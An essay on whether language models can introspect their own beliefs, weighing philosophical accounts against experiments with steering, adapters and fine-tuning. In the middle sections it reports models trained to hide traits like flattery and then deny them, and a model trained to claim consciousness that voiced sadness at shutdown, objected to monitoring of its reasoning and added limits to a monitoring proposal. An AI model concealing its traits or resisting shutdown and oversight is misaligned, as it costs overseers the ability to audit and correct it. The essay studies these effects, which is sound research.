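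For broad tendencies, the models' self-reports resemble those of a self-blind thinker that draws on what it has read about AI assistants. The largest models did not do detectably better. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved narrow self-predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted, so the trained models partly described how they had behaved before training.

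They suggest a reason their results differ from Binder's. A network computes its answer to a single prompt while processing that prompt, so training can connect a self-report to that computation. But no single computation contains the rate at which the model would give in to users across hundreds of conversations.

A belief shows itself across many inferences and choices, as a broad tendency does, but the cake model can answer "Do cakes bake at 450°F?" from a single prompt. A model could therefore report its beliefs by transparency even if it could not accurately report how often it flatters people. Blandfort and Pawar's findings suggest that some models are blind to their dispositions, but are weak evidence that models are blind to their beliefs.

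### Dispositions that models were never trained to describe

Training a disposition can also change how a model describes it, even if the training contains no self-descriptions. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they trained models on examples of risky choices. The examples didn't label the choices as risk-seeking or describe the models, but the models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked in a new conversation about their attitude to lotteries. Similarly, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models rated themselves as more harmful after training made them behave harmfully, and stopped doing so after further training reversed the change.

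These self-reports were up to date, even though the models hadn't seen their own choices in the conversation. This is hard for the self-blindness account to explain. However, the training examples may have changed both the choices and the self-descriptions directly, without the model detecting its own disposition.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, investigated how small a change to the network could produce the effect. They used three of Betley's settings: risky choices, insecure computer code, and a game in which the model tries to make someone say a particular word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. They left the network's original parameters fixed and trained a small addition to them, called a *LoRA adapter*. If W is an original table of parameters and x its input, the adapted output is

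h = Wx + (α/r) B(Ax),

where A and B are small trained tables, α sets the strength and r is the *rank*. At rank 1, Ax is a single number, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector B. This is much like activation steering, except that the strength depends on the input.

Bozoukov and colleagues compared a rank-1 adapter in a single layer with a rank-32 adapter throughout the network. They also tried replacing the adapter with a constant steering vector, which they either extracted from the adapter's effects or trained directly. The scores measure how often the models' answers correctly described their trained behaviour.

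| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Vector extracted from the adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
| Vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Adding one vector could thus do nearly as much as fine-tuning. Lindsey takes an earlier, similar result for risky choices as a sign that models learn about their tendencies partly by introspection. But that result also fits causal bypassing. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A vector that made everything about risk more prominent could lead a model both to choose the riskier lottery and to answer "risk", without the disposition causing the answer. Asking the same model what another person prefers would help distinguish these explanations.

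*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) found that the earlier effect weakens when the trained behaviour appears only after a particular trigger, which also fits bypassing. If the vector is inactive when someone asks an ordinary question about the model, it can't influence the answer. A model with lasting knowledge of its disposition could still report it.

The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and neither worked well in place of the other. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that the models have separate forms of self-awareness for separate subjects. But a single mechanism could still detect both dispositions, since one detector can respond to different inputs.

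### Reporting trained preferences

A vague tendency to talk about risk cannot explain what Plunkett and colleagues found, because their models had to report five numbers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in features such as size and ceiling height. For each character, they picked five random weights between −100 and 100. If aᵢ is an option's score on feature i and wᵢ is the weight of that feature, the character always chose the option with the larger total

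w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅.

The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and inferred the weights they were using from their decisions. These weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights in use. Models without the training could not have guessed the weights in use, since their answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with them.

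Further training on correct reports about half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The models had not simply learned a list of weights, because the training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences Plunkett and colleagues had not trained into the models. For these, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

Since the weights were random and the models never saw their own choices in the conversation, neither common sense nor recent behaviour can explain the reports. But the models had seen thousands of choices in training, from which an outsider could also estimate the weights. The study did not train an observer model on those choices to describe somebody else's preferences. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected, because training a model to use certain weights might also have given it a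 tendency to report them.

It is also unclear whose preferences the models reported. They had learned to answer as Macbeth, Thor and 98 others, so a model could have known Macbeth's taste in flats as a novelist knows a character's. The experiment shows that a model can state quantities that its training expressed only through choices, but not that the model ascribed those preferences to itself or that it could do the same for a belief.

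### Training a model to deny a trait

Training can also suppress an accurate self-report without removing the trait it describes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 traits each, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. Some models learned the trait from example conversations and others from 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, a fictional assistant whose name the researchers told the models to use. Many of the models readily admitted the trait when asked. The researchers then trained them on conversations with such admissions removed. The models admitted their traits far less often, but still showed them more strongly than the original Llama did.

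The researchers directly trained the models to deny that they flatter people, so these false denials may not show a failure of self-knowledge. The models' earlier admissions suggest that they could previously describe themselves correctly, and the training may have changed only what they say about themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives a similar reason for caution, since training models to affirm that they have thoughts made them report more of the concepts injected into them.

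The models that had learned from documents admitted their traits more readily than those that had learned from examples. A self-blind model should show this pattern, because the documents describe the trait and the examples only display it. But the pattern is weak evidence for self-blindness, since a description could also make a model with some access to its own dispositions admit the trait more readily.

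Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, reversed the denials. They gave hundreds of copies of Llama different traits and trained a single LoRA adapter to make each copy describe its own. They then added this adapter to the 56 AuditBench models, which they had not used to train it. With the adapter, 50 of these models gave at least some correct descriptions of their own traits.

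Information about the traits had therefore survived the training to deny them. But the adapter may have created a new way to detect a trait, as training models to detect steering did, instead of restoring an existing self-ascription. It also worked less well on traits that had been present throughout the adapter's training. It described two such traits correctly in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same traits afterwards. The adapter may partly detect differences from the model on which it was trained, which would help explain why it was worse at describing traits that model already had.

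These experiments show that training can separate a model's disposition from its reports of that disposition. They don't refute Shoemaker, because his thesis is about available beliefs. They also don't show whether a model that denied having a trait judged that it lacked the trait.

### Training that changes only the self-report

The reverse experiment would train the cake model to say "I believe that cakes bake at 450°F" without teaching it anything about ovens. All three accounts allow that this might change only what the model says, but they make different predictions if it produces a genuine self-ascription. Shoemaker denied that people can wrongly think they have a belief, so he would expect the model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, perhaps while also holding a contradictory belief in 350°F. Defenders of the reverse thesis would also expect it to have the 450°F belief. On the inner-sense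 view, the self-ascription could be false, and the oven code could still use 350°F. A self-blind model might also accept the false self-ascription, but it should correct itself after reading its own code.

If the oven code changed to 450°F, the result would be hard to interpret. People usually say "I believe that p" when they take p to be true, so training a model on that sentence may also teach it that p. The model might also reason that it is well informed, so what it believes is probably correct. Unchanged code would be more useful evidence against Shoemaker, if the researcher could show that the model was ascribing the belief to itself and not just producing the words.

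The closest experiments so far have trained models to make broader claims about themselves. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, to say that it is conscious and has feelings while still describing itself as an AI. They used 600 short examples, then tested 20 preferences that the examples did not mention. After training, the model expressed sadness about being shut down and a desire for more independence and a lasting memory, and it objected to people monitoring its reasoning. It showed no clear change in its attitude to having a physical body or to researchers testing it with hostile prompts.

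Some of its actions changed too. When a user invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added limits on the monitoring. But it acted on its new preferences only when the researchers prompted it to, and it still helped with tasks it said conflicted with them. Two other models, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek V3.1, changed in the same directions but less strongly.

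These results show that training a model on one self-report can affect its other self-reports and some of its choices. The model may have learned to play a conscious AI and inferred what such a character would want, rather than discovered preferences it already had. Prompting GPT-4.1 without this fine-tuning to act as if it were conscious generally produced even larger changes in the same direction, which fits that explanation. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports that related training on text about autonomy and inner perception affected different models' conversations in different ways. A model's willingness to commit to an answer and its ability to resist a user's mistaken opinion did not always change together.

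Training on self-reports can also affect first-order beliefs. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) found that training models not to attribute consciousness to themselves also made them less inclined to attribute minds to animals and natural objects. The researchers reversed this by steering the models with a vector for consciousness, or by disabling the activation direction associated with refusals.

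However, "I am conscious" is a claim about an AI system, so a model that accepts or rejects it has reason to revise its views about other possible minds. "I believe that cakes bake at 450°F" is a claim about the model's belief, and it can be true whatever the right temperature is. A test of the reverse thesis would have to train a model on sentences of this second kind and then examine the oven code.

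## Results that every theory can explain

None of the experiments with steering, ablation or fine-tuning has ruled out any of the three accounts. Most of them concern injected concepts, traits or preferences, whereas the accounts are about belief. But even an experiment on belief can leave the dispute where it was if defenders of each account can explain the result once they have seen it. How far a result favours account A over account B depends on how probable each account made it:

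odds of A against B afterwards = odds before × P(result | A) / P(result | B).

Suppose a result is 90% likely if theory A is true and 10% likely if theory B is true, so it favours A by nine to one. If a defender of B adds an assumption that raises the 10% to 90%, the result no longer favours either theory. But the assumption might be false, so the defender should accept that B with the assumption was less likely than B alone before the result was known.

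The table shows how defenders of each account can explain five kinds of result.

| Result | Constitutive view | Inner sense | Self-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model detects injected concepts more often than chance | A concept is not a belief, so the view predicts nothing | The detector works, at least sometimes | The injection biases the answer, or the text contains a clue |
| The model fails to detect them | As above | The detector missed them | The model had no public evidence |
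| "p?" and "Do you believe that p?" get matching new answers | One state produces both answers | The detector picked up the new belief | The model assumes that it believes what is correct |
| After training, the model acts on p but reports its old belief | It has both beliefs, is not rational or is insincere | The detector missed the new belief | Its evidence about itself is out of date |
| The model has learned to deny a state that it has | Training changed only its words | Training changed its words or its detector | It accepts what training taught it about itself |

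### Detecting an injection without visible evidence

The result in the first row is the hardest for the self-blindness account to explain. When Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection before naming the concept, nothing in the text distinguished that trial from one without an injection. One reply is that the injection merely distorted the output, so the "yes" was not a report. *Introspection or Entropy* defends this explanation for open models, and tests whether an injection also makes "yes" a more likely answer to unrelated factual questions.

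This reply is legitimate because it makes a testable prediction: if injection biases a model towards "yes", the model should also say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lindsey found no such increase in Claude. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that Qwen's answers to unrelated questions did shift, but less than its answers about injection. A bias towards "yes" also can't explain how Qwen picked the injected concept from a shuffled list. At best, its choices carried 1.36 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the concept, and this score had a correlation of 0.68 with how well the model detected injections.

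Defenders can instead limit self-blindness to beliefs. Carruthers similarly thinks that people must interpret themselves to learn what they believe or intend, but have direct access to what they see, hear and imagine, according to a review of his book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He proposed this long before Lindsey's experiments, so he didn't devise it to explain away their results. A model might likewise sense an injected concept, somewhat as a person notices a ringing in the ears, but have no direct access to its beliefs. Defenders must then say whether the model can use such sensations as evidence of what it believes. If it can, it has evidence that no outsider has, and it isn't self-blind.

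Failures to detect an injection seem to support self-blindness, but an inner-sense theorist can say that something masked a working detector. Parrott explains some human mistakes this way, since tiredness or distraction can stop people from noticing what they believe. The explanation is more convincing if removing the supposed mask restores the ability. This apparently happened in Gemma, where *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that a single fixed vector greatly raised detection.

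### Why matching answers are uninformative

If a model uses transparency, any intervention that changes its answer about cakes will also change its answer about its belief. The two answers would match even if the model had no detector and its beliefs did not include self-ascriptions.

The review of Carruthers's book points out that "access to one's beliefs" is ambiguous. It can mean access to *what* one believes, such as that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, or access to *the fact that* one believes it. Carruthers's critics Friedman and Petrashek argued that people must have direct access to their own beliefs because they use them to understand others. For example, a person relies on their own belief about the date of the battle to conclude that Louise, an expert on British history, knows the date. The reviewer replies that this requires only the first kind of access. Similarly,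 a model can use its figure for cakes to answer a question about its belief without representing the figure as something it believes.

Even proof that a model used transparency might do little to decide between the theories, because philosophers disagree about what the method involves. Suppose someone silently judges that whales are mammals and concludes, "I believe that whales are mammals." Carruthers argues that the judgement must have some link to whatever draws the conclusion, and that such a link amounts to an inner sense. The reviewer replies that Carruthers doesn't think reasoning in general requires an inner sense, so it is unclear why this reasoning should. Shoemaker could also fit the method into his account. In *Self-Intimation and Second-Order Belief* (2012), he held that people's available beliefs can be their reasons for self-ascriptions.

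A thinker's answers can also match each other but conflict with what the thinker really believes. Parrott adapts an example from Christopher Peacocke about someone who believes that degrees from their own university are far superior to others, but may not realise it even after thinking carefully. This person might well say no when asked whether the degrees are superior, and no again when asked whether they believe it. A mismatch is more informative, because a model that answers yes to "p?" and no to "Do you believe that p?" isn't using transparency, at least for that question.

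### Outdated reports and learned denials

Outdated self-reports are the hardest for the constitutive view to explain. Suppose training makes the cake model agree that 450°F is the correct baking temperature and use it in its recipes, but the model still says it believes the correct temperature is 350°F and denies believing it is 450°F. Shoemaker's defenders could say, as he did about apparent false self-ascriptions, that the model has two contradictory beliefs and correctly reports the old one.

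That explains only half of the case. The new belief is available, since the model assents to it and reasons from it, so Shoemaker's thesis implies that the model also believes that it has this belief. His defenders would still have to explain why the model denies having it. It is also easy to claim without evidence that the old belief survives. If it does, 350°F should guide at least some of the model's inferences or choices. Knowing that other people recommend 350°F would not count as having the old belief.

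Every account can explain learned denials, because a thinker can have self-knowledge without expressing it. Lindsey points out that some animals may introspect although they have no language. A model may also describe itself correctly without self-knowledge, as when it calls itself a "transformer-based language model", the usual kind, only because training taught it to. So if a model that flatters people has learned to deny it, the denial doesn't show whether the model knows that it flatters them.

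### Three escape routes

Defenders of the constitutive view can reject an apparent counterexample by denying that the system has the belief, is rational or has the concept of belief. Parrott notes that they can also narrow the class of states that the thesis covers. Akeel Bilgrami, for example, applies his version only to what he calls commitments, and treats attitudes that people are unaware of as a different kind of state. Parrott accepts that such responses are possible, but objects that they make ordinary mistakes about oneself harder to explain than they need to be.

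Defenders of the thesis can fairly appeal to the rationality proviso when the system fails a test unrelated to self-ascription. For example, Gemma's mathematics score collapsed after it was trained to detect steering, which would be a fair reason not to count it as rational. But if the missing self-ascription is the only sign of irrationality, they have made the thesis true by definition.

Shoemaker might answer that rationality and self-knowledge can't be tested separately. He argued that people can't see what is wrong with an inconsistent set of claims unless they are aware of believing them. Fricke, in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, argues that this is a mistake. An experimenter can proceed without settling the dispute, by giving the model new evidence that conflicts with its beliefs and scoring how well it revises them, without asking what it believes. If Shoemaker is right, a model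 that no longer ascribes beliefs to itself should revise them less well. If it revises them as well as before, his defenders can't cite poor revision as evidence that it is irrational.

The same problem arises with the concept of belief. *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* suggests that having this concept may partly consist in having introspective access to one's beliefs. If so, any model that couldn't ascribe beliefs to itself would automatically fail the proviso. This is another reason to test only its understanding of other people's beliefs.

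An inner-sense theorist has an even easier way out, because a detector can be as reliable or unreliable as the data require. As before, b is how often the cake model has the belief and s is how often it ascribes the belief to itself. If the detector responds to the belief with probability h and gives a false alarm with probability f, then

s = hb + f(1 − b).

Suppose steering raises b from 5% to 90%. If s also rises from 5% to 90%, the detector is perfect, with h = 100% and f = 0. If s stays at 5%, the detector detects nothing, and h and f are both 5%. If s rises from 5% to 47.5%, then h = 52.5% and f = 2.5%. With two measurements and two adjustable numbers, the theorist can fit almost any result.

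A new case can count against the theory if the theorist keeps the same values for it. With the last pair of values, s should be 27.5% when b is 50%. The theorist may have good reasons to expect a different result, for example because a stronger vector is easier to detect, but has to state those reasons before the measurement.

A theorist can also say more about what the detector responds to. In *We Are Not All ‘Self‐Blind’*, Georges Rey suggests that the mind tags the outputs of some of its processes, roughly as a computer labels documents, and that people introspect by attending to combinations of these tags. If a model worked this way, giving a supposition the tags of a belief should make the model ascribe that belief to itself. An experiment could show this prediction to be false if the theorist specifies which tags mark a belief.

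Someone who thinks a model is self-blind can always suggest that it found another clue. If an outsider may have the network's parameters and unlimited computing power, no result could refute this view, because the outsider could work out anything the model knows about itself. Song and colleagues rule out this defence by limiting how much computation the outsider can use.

A defender can legitimately appeal to subtle evidence if they name the clue and show that a matched observer can use it. Singh and colleagues did much the same with their probe for competing beliefs. Rey doubts that inference from sensations, behaviour and context could be as reliable as people are about their own attitudes. Researchers can test that doubt in a language model by using a matched observer.

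Doing better than the observer wouldn't prove that the model has direct access to its beliefs. The review of Carruthers's book distinguishes knowing one's own mind better than others do from knowing it without interpretation. A thinker could know its own mind by interpretation and still do better than others because it has more evidence. A thinker with direct access could also use it badly and do no better than others.

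### Whether an experiment can test an a priori thesis

Shoemaker argued for his thesis a priori, by reasoning about what belief and rationality are instead of observing thinkers. Experiments can still bear on it, though a defender might deny this, because if the thesis holds necessarily, it holds for every language model that exists. Philosophers can work out what would count as a rational thinker that lacks the self-ascription, but whether a particular model is one is an empirical question. One clear case would be a counterexample, but a thousand models that fit the thesis wouldn't show that it is necessary.

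A well-documented counterexample could reasonably outweigh the a priori argument about George. A defender could reply that the argument shows in advance that any apparent counterexample must be a mistake. Mathematicians reason this way when a computer's output contradicts a proof, and they are usually right to suspect the program, but they can check each step of the proof, whereas critics dispute several steps of the argument about George. Rey concludes that Shoemaker's a priori arguments fail and that the question is empirical. Cox (2020) reports that philosophers widely reject constitutive accounts of introspective belief.

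A counterexample must not depend on a borderline belief. Parrott discusses an argument by Timothy Williamson in which someone's confidence that p falls very gradually. At some moment it drops below the level needed for belief, but the person can't tell that moment from the one before, and so is probably still disposed to think that they believe p. For the same reason, a model that had only just come to believe the 450°F claim, and did not yet ascribe the belief to itself, would be weak evidence against Shoemaker. The evidence would be much stronger if the model relied on the claim in nearly every task and still did not ascribe the belief to itself.

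Some of the dispute would remain philosophical. Parrott doubts that a link is really necessary if it holds only under certain conditions, such as when the thinker is rational, and no experiment on a language model can settle whether he is right.

### Different mechanisms for the same state

Functionalists can also reply that different physical mechanisms can realize the same mental state. According to the guide to Shoemaker's lectures, two thinkers who both believe sled riding is fun may have different core and total realizations of that belief. Finding a circuit that affects self-reports therefore wouldn't refute Shoemaker, because the circuit might just be part of what realizes the self-ascription in that network.

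This is a good reply to evidence about wiring alone, but not to evidence that a function is missing. Suppose the cake model doesn't follow the bakery's rule for assistants that believe the 450°F claim, doesn't report the belief and shows no other effect of a self-ascription. Then, on the functionalist's own theory, it has no self-ascription, because nothing in it has a self-ascription's effects. A backup mechanism would matter only if it restored some of them.

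The reply also makes it harder to defend the claim that a belief and its self-ascription share a core. The guide raises the questions of how this could be true in every possible thinker, and whether philosophers should worry about a priori arguments that imply how brains must work. If a model had separate cores for the two states, Shoemaker's defenders could turn to his other suggestion, that the total realizations merely overlap. On the guide's reading, a belief would then tend to cause its self-ascription. This is close to the inner-sense view, except that Shoemaker would regard the tendency as part of the belief's nature.

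### Choosing the tests before the intervention

All three escape routes are easiest to use after the result is known. Researchers should therefore decide before they intervene how they will test whether the model has the belief, is rational and has the concept of belief, and what scores it needs to pass. They should also write down what effects they expect a self-ascription to have besides the words "I believe that p". *Introspection in LLMs*, a proposal for studying the subject, similarly urges researchers to state their assumptions and definitions.

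Suppose a researcher counts the cake model as rational if its score on unrelated reasoning problems falls by no more than 3 points. If the score falls by 2 points and the self-ascription disappears, defenders of Shoemaker can't then demand a limit of 1 point. If it falls by 20 points, the researcher can't claim a counterexample. Both sides should agree on the limit in advance. Inner-sense theorists should also commit in advance to which states their detector covers, and defenders of self-blindness to what public evidence the observer will receive.

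The proposal also assumes that introspection means the same thing in people, animals and AI systems, even if they do it differently. If so, researchers can try their criteria on people first. Most adults can say what they believe, so a test of rationality that most of them fail is too strict for this purpose. But if a test is too easy, a model could pass it by repeating familiar answers, as some seem to have done with Moore's paradox.

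Choosing criteria early doesn't guarantee that they are good. Shoemaker and Fricke would still disagree about whether rational revision requires self-knowledge. But if the researcher publishes separate scores for belief, reasoning and understanding of other minds, each philosopher can see whether the model meets his own standard. A critic who proposes a new standard after seeing the scores should test it on another model.

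## Experiments that could tell the theories apart

Agreeing on criteria in advance helps only if the theories predict different results, as they could in four experiments. Each experiment starts from beliefs that the researcher controls and can be run on open models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

### Changing a belief and little else

The researcher has to change one belief thoroughly without harming the model's reasoning or its concept of belief. Techniques that overwrite single facts in the parameters are very local, but Slocum and colleagues found that the resulting models rarely used the new facts. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) suggests that this is because a model can give the new answer in ordinary text while the knowledge stored in its parameters stays much the same. One check is to offer the model a choice between its old answer, the new answer and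 "uncertain". Unless the new belief passes such checks, the model may not hold it, so a missing self-ascription would not help decide between the theories.

Training on invented documents works better, but it has side effects. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that it makes models treat unrelated fictions as real. After Qwen3 14B was trained on documents describing a hidden trait, the probability it gave that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%. Shoemaker's defenders could fairly say that such a model is not normally rational.

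Nutter and colleagues propose *grafting* instead. Developers first train a base model to predict text and then train it further to become an assistant. In grafting, researchers train the base model on the invented documents and add the resulting change to the finished assistant:

edited assistant = assistant + (base model after the documents − base model before them).

Grafting reduced the figure for Harry Potter to 25%. In a separate test with five false facts, it scored 82 out of 100 for how strongly it implanted the beliefs, compared with 93 for the usual method. But it prevented 73% of the drift towards believing in made-up things and 94% of the loss in general ability. It also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model with 284 billion parameters, though it prevented less of the damage there.

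Nutter and colleagues also measured whether a model still had stable preferences. They asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items, fitted a statistical model to its choices, and calculated

D = average of |2P(x over y) − 1|,

where P is the fitted probability that the model prefers x to y. D is 100% for a model with a firm preference in every pair and 0 for one that chooses at random. Qwen3 14B scored 65.3% before training on the hidden traits, 33.4% after the usual method and 44.5% after grafting. Grafting therefore limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, so a researcher should run such tests before and after every change.

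### Switching one of two beliefs during a conversation

A model can use transparency to answer "Do you believe that cakes bake at 450°F?" but not "Which of your beliefs has just changed?", because considering the facts as they now seem doesn't show how they seemed before.

For this experiment, the researcher invents a cake, so that the model has no earlier beliefs about it. Each of four LoRA adapters makes the model believe a different combination of baking temperature (350°F or 450°F) and time (30 or 50 minutes). With one adapter in place, the model reads the opening of a conversation. The researcher then swaps that adapter for one that changes only the temperature or only the time.

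The opening has to make the model use both beliefs without stating them. For example, a user could ask whether the cake could be ready within three hours. The answer is always yes, so the text is the same in every trial, and only the stored vectors from the opening can carry traces of the earlier beliefs. After the swap, the researcher makes several copies of the conversation and asks a different question in each, so that no answer can influence another.

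| | Constitutive view | Inner sense | Self-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What temperature does it bake at?" and oven code | Follow the new belief | Follow the new belief | Follow the new belief |
| "Do you believe that it bakes at 450°F?" | Follows the new belief | Usually follows it | Follows it only by guesswork |
| "Has your belief about the temperature or the time changed?" | Above 50% if the model remembers what it believed | Above 50% if the detector's earlier reading left a trace | 50% |

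For each final pair of beliefs, the experimenters should change the temperature in half of the trials and the time in the other half. A model that uses only its present beliefs will then be right about which one changed half the time, as will a model that can detect a change but not what changed. The matched observer, an unaltered copy of the same model that reads the same conversation, can't do better either. It also needs no more computation than the model itself, which is the limit that Song and colleagues set for a third party.

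A fine-tuned model that is simply asked whether its beliefs have changed might sense that it had recently learned something about the topic without knowing that it had changed its mind. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a narrow topic, including false advice about cakes, leaves a bias towards that topic in the activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts in turn. A probe could tell facts about people in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After extra training, a model could say which of two training stages a name came from 79.8% of the time. Balancing the changes also deals with this problem. In the switching experiment, the model learned about temperature and time equally recently, so sensing what it had recently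 learned wouldn't help it answer.

A score well above 50% would count strongly against self-blindness, and would show that the model doesn't rely on transparency alone. About 150 trials would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 60% from guessing. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because none of the accounts implies that a thinker remembers what it used to believe. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives another reason to expect failures. After researchers altered models' internal representation of what a user had asked, the models defended a request they had never received. Any check the models made relied on the altered representation, so it confirmed the mistake.

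The researcher must also show that the belief produces the self-report. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) objects that when steering changes a self-report, this may show only that the report depends on an earlier step in its own production. Training the adapters on documents about the cake that contain no self-descriptions partly answers the objection. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that steering changed models' numerical ratings of their own states, but that the ratings were not specific to the state in question. It also found no strong evidence that the ratings reflected the state the model was in before it was asked. Asking about two beliefs at once tests for specificity, and the researcher can use oven code to confirm that the belief has changed before asking the model about itself.

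In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how active a single neuron was. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers replaced the neuron's value, reports about neurons in late layers were often no better than chance. The models had learned to predict the value from other clues, which the researchers call bypassing. Their test therefore requires accuracy on both natural and altered values, since accuracy only on natural values indicates bypassing, and a model that is accurate only on altered values may merely be detecting disturbances.

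For beliefs, the natural cases could be obscure opinions on which closely related models differ without being edited. If the models agreed, self-knowledge would add little. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in how well a model did on different school subjects was specific to that model.

Steering could replace the adapters, but it is harder to do well. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) found that changing an encoded belief at one token and one layer had no effect on a model's recommendations. To change them, the researchers had to intervene on 32 tokens and several layers. In the upper layers, they could read the belief, but altering it did not change the recommendation.

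### Searching for a part that only self-ascription needs

A second experiment tests directly for the result that Shoemaker's thesis rules out. The researcher confirms that a model ascribes implanted beliefs to itself more accurately than a matched observer could, then searches for a small group of attention heads whose replacement removes this advantage.

Zou and colleagues have a suitable search method. Let z be a head's normal output and z₀ its output in a comparison run, here one about a claim that the model doesn't believe. The head's output then becomes

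z + m(z₀ − z),

where m is 1 for the heads to be replaced and 0 for the rest. Training adjusts all the values of m together, so it can find heads that matter only in combination. Zou and colleagues replaced 32 heads, about 3 to 4% of the total, and compared the effect with that of 32 random heads from the same layers. For beliefs, the search should favour groups of heads that remove the words "I believe that p" without changing the model's answers about the world or about other people. The final tests should use new beliefs and the bakery's rule for assistants that believe 450°F is correct. Because the search never used that rule, it can show whether the model has lost more than a form of words.

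Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, offer a more precise way to search. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red" and swapped small parts of the activations between runs. One part held a colour, and swapping it changed answers about both Anna's belief and reality. Another part, active when the model answered, selected which of the two colours to use. A researcher could look for a similar selector for the model's own beliefs. If the same selector also handled Anna's beliefs, that would favour self-blindness. But the colour a model believes the cup to be is always the colour it takes to be real, so the search would need tasks such as the bakery's rule.

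The researcher also needs a fixed battery of tests for everything that should survive. Besides first-order belief and unrelated reasoning, it should cover three abilities:

- **Belief revision.** The model receives evidence against some of its beliefs, and the researcher scores how sensibly its other answers change.
- **Correcting its own errors.** *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) alters a model's own answer and watches for an unprompted reaction, because models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed tampering. The same errors in somebody else's answer serve as a comparison.
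- **Ascribing beliefs to others.** After learning that someone has a false belief, the model should be able to say both what that person believes and what is true. *Mechanist* (2026) uses questions of this kind, and found attention heads in the Pythia models that matter for answering them.

These tests shouldn't rely on textbook examples. Zheng and colleagues report that the Qwen models and Claude Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning about his paradox, so they could pass by recall. Tests of other people's false beliefs may not isolate the concept of belief. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) identifies attention heads that detect a mismatch between the world and any representation of it, including an out-of-date photograph. If an ablation lowered scores on photographs as well as beliefs,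 it would have damaged something more general than the concept of belief.

The closest precedent concerns minds in general instead of beliefs. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) reports that safety training can suppress models' claims to have minds without impairing their understanding of other people. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, removing the effects of that training raised a model's rating of its own mind from 2.17 to 4.77. Its score on one theory-of-mind test fell by a statistically insignificant 1.43 points, and its score on another hardly changed. But the model gave the minds of chatbots in general about the same rating as its own, so the change wasn't specific to itself.

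### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the researcher and Shoemaker's defenders agree that a fall of 3 percentage points in any of the five other abilities would be too much. Even a harmless ablation changes the outcome on some test items, say 3% for the better and 3% for the worse. The researcher wants an 80% chance that all five abilities pass when none has really fallen, which requires about a 96% chance for each. The number of items needed for each ability is then

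n = (1.645 + 1.71)² × 0.06 / 0.03² ≈ 750.

The 1.645 limits the risk of missing a 3-point fall to 5%, and the 1.71 corresponds to the 96%. The items must be independent, so ten questions about each of 75 beliefs would not be enough. With 750 items, the margin of error is 1.645 × √(0.06/750), or about 1.5 points, so an ability passes if its score falls by less than 1.5 points.

The table gives the model's scores in percent. The last three columns show a typical pattern that each theory would predict if self-ascription disappeared, though on the constitutive view the damage could affect different abilities.

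| Ability | Before | After | Constitutive view | Inner sense | Self-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it believes | 90 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Applies to itself a rule for those who hold a belief | 87 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Relies on its beliefs in inferences and choices | 92 | 91 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
| Revises its beliefs | 84 | 83 | 55 | 84 | 83 |
| Corrects its own errors | 79 | 78 | 50 | 79 | 78 |
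| Solves unrelated problems | 81 | 81 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
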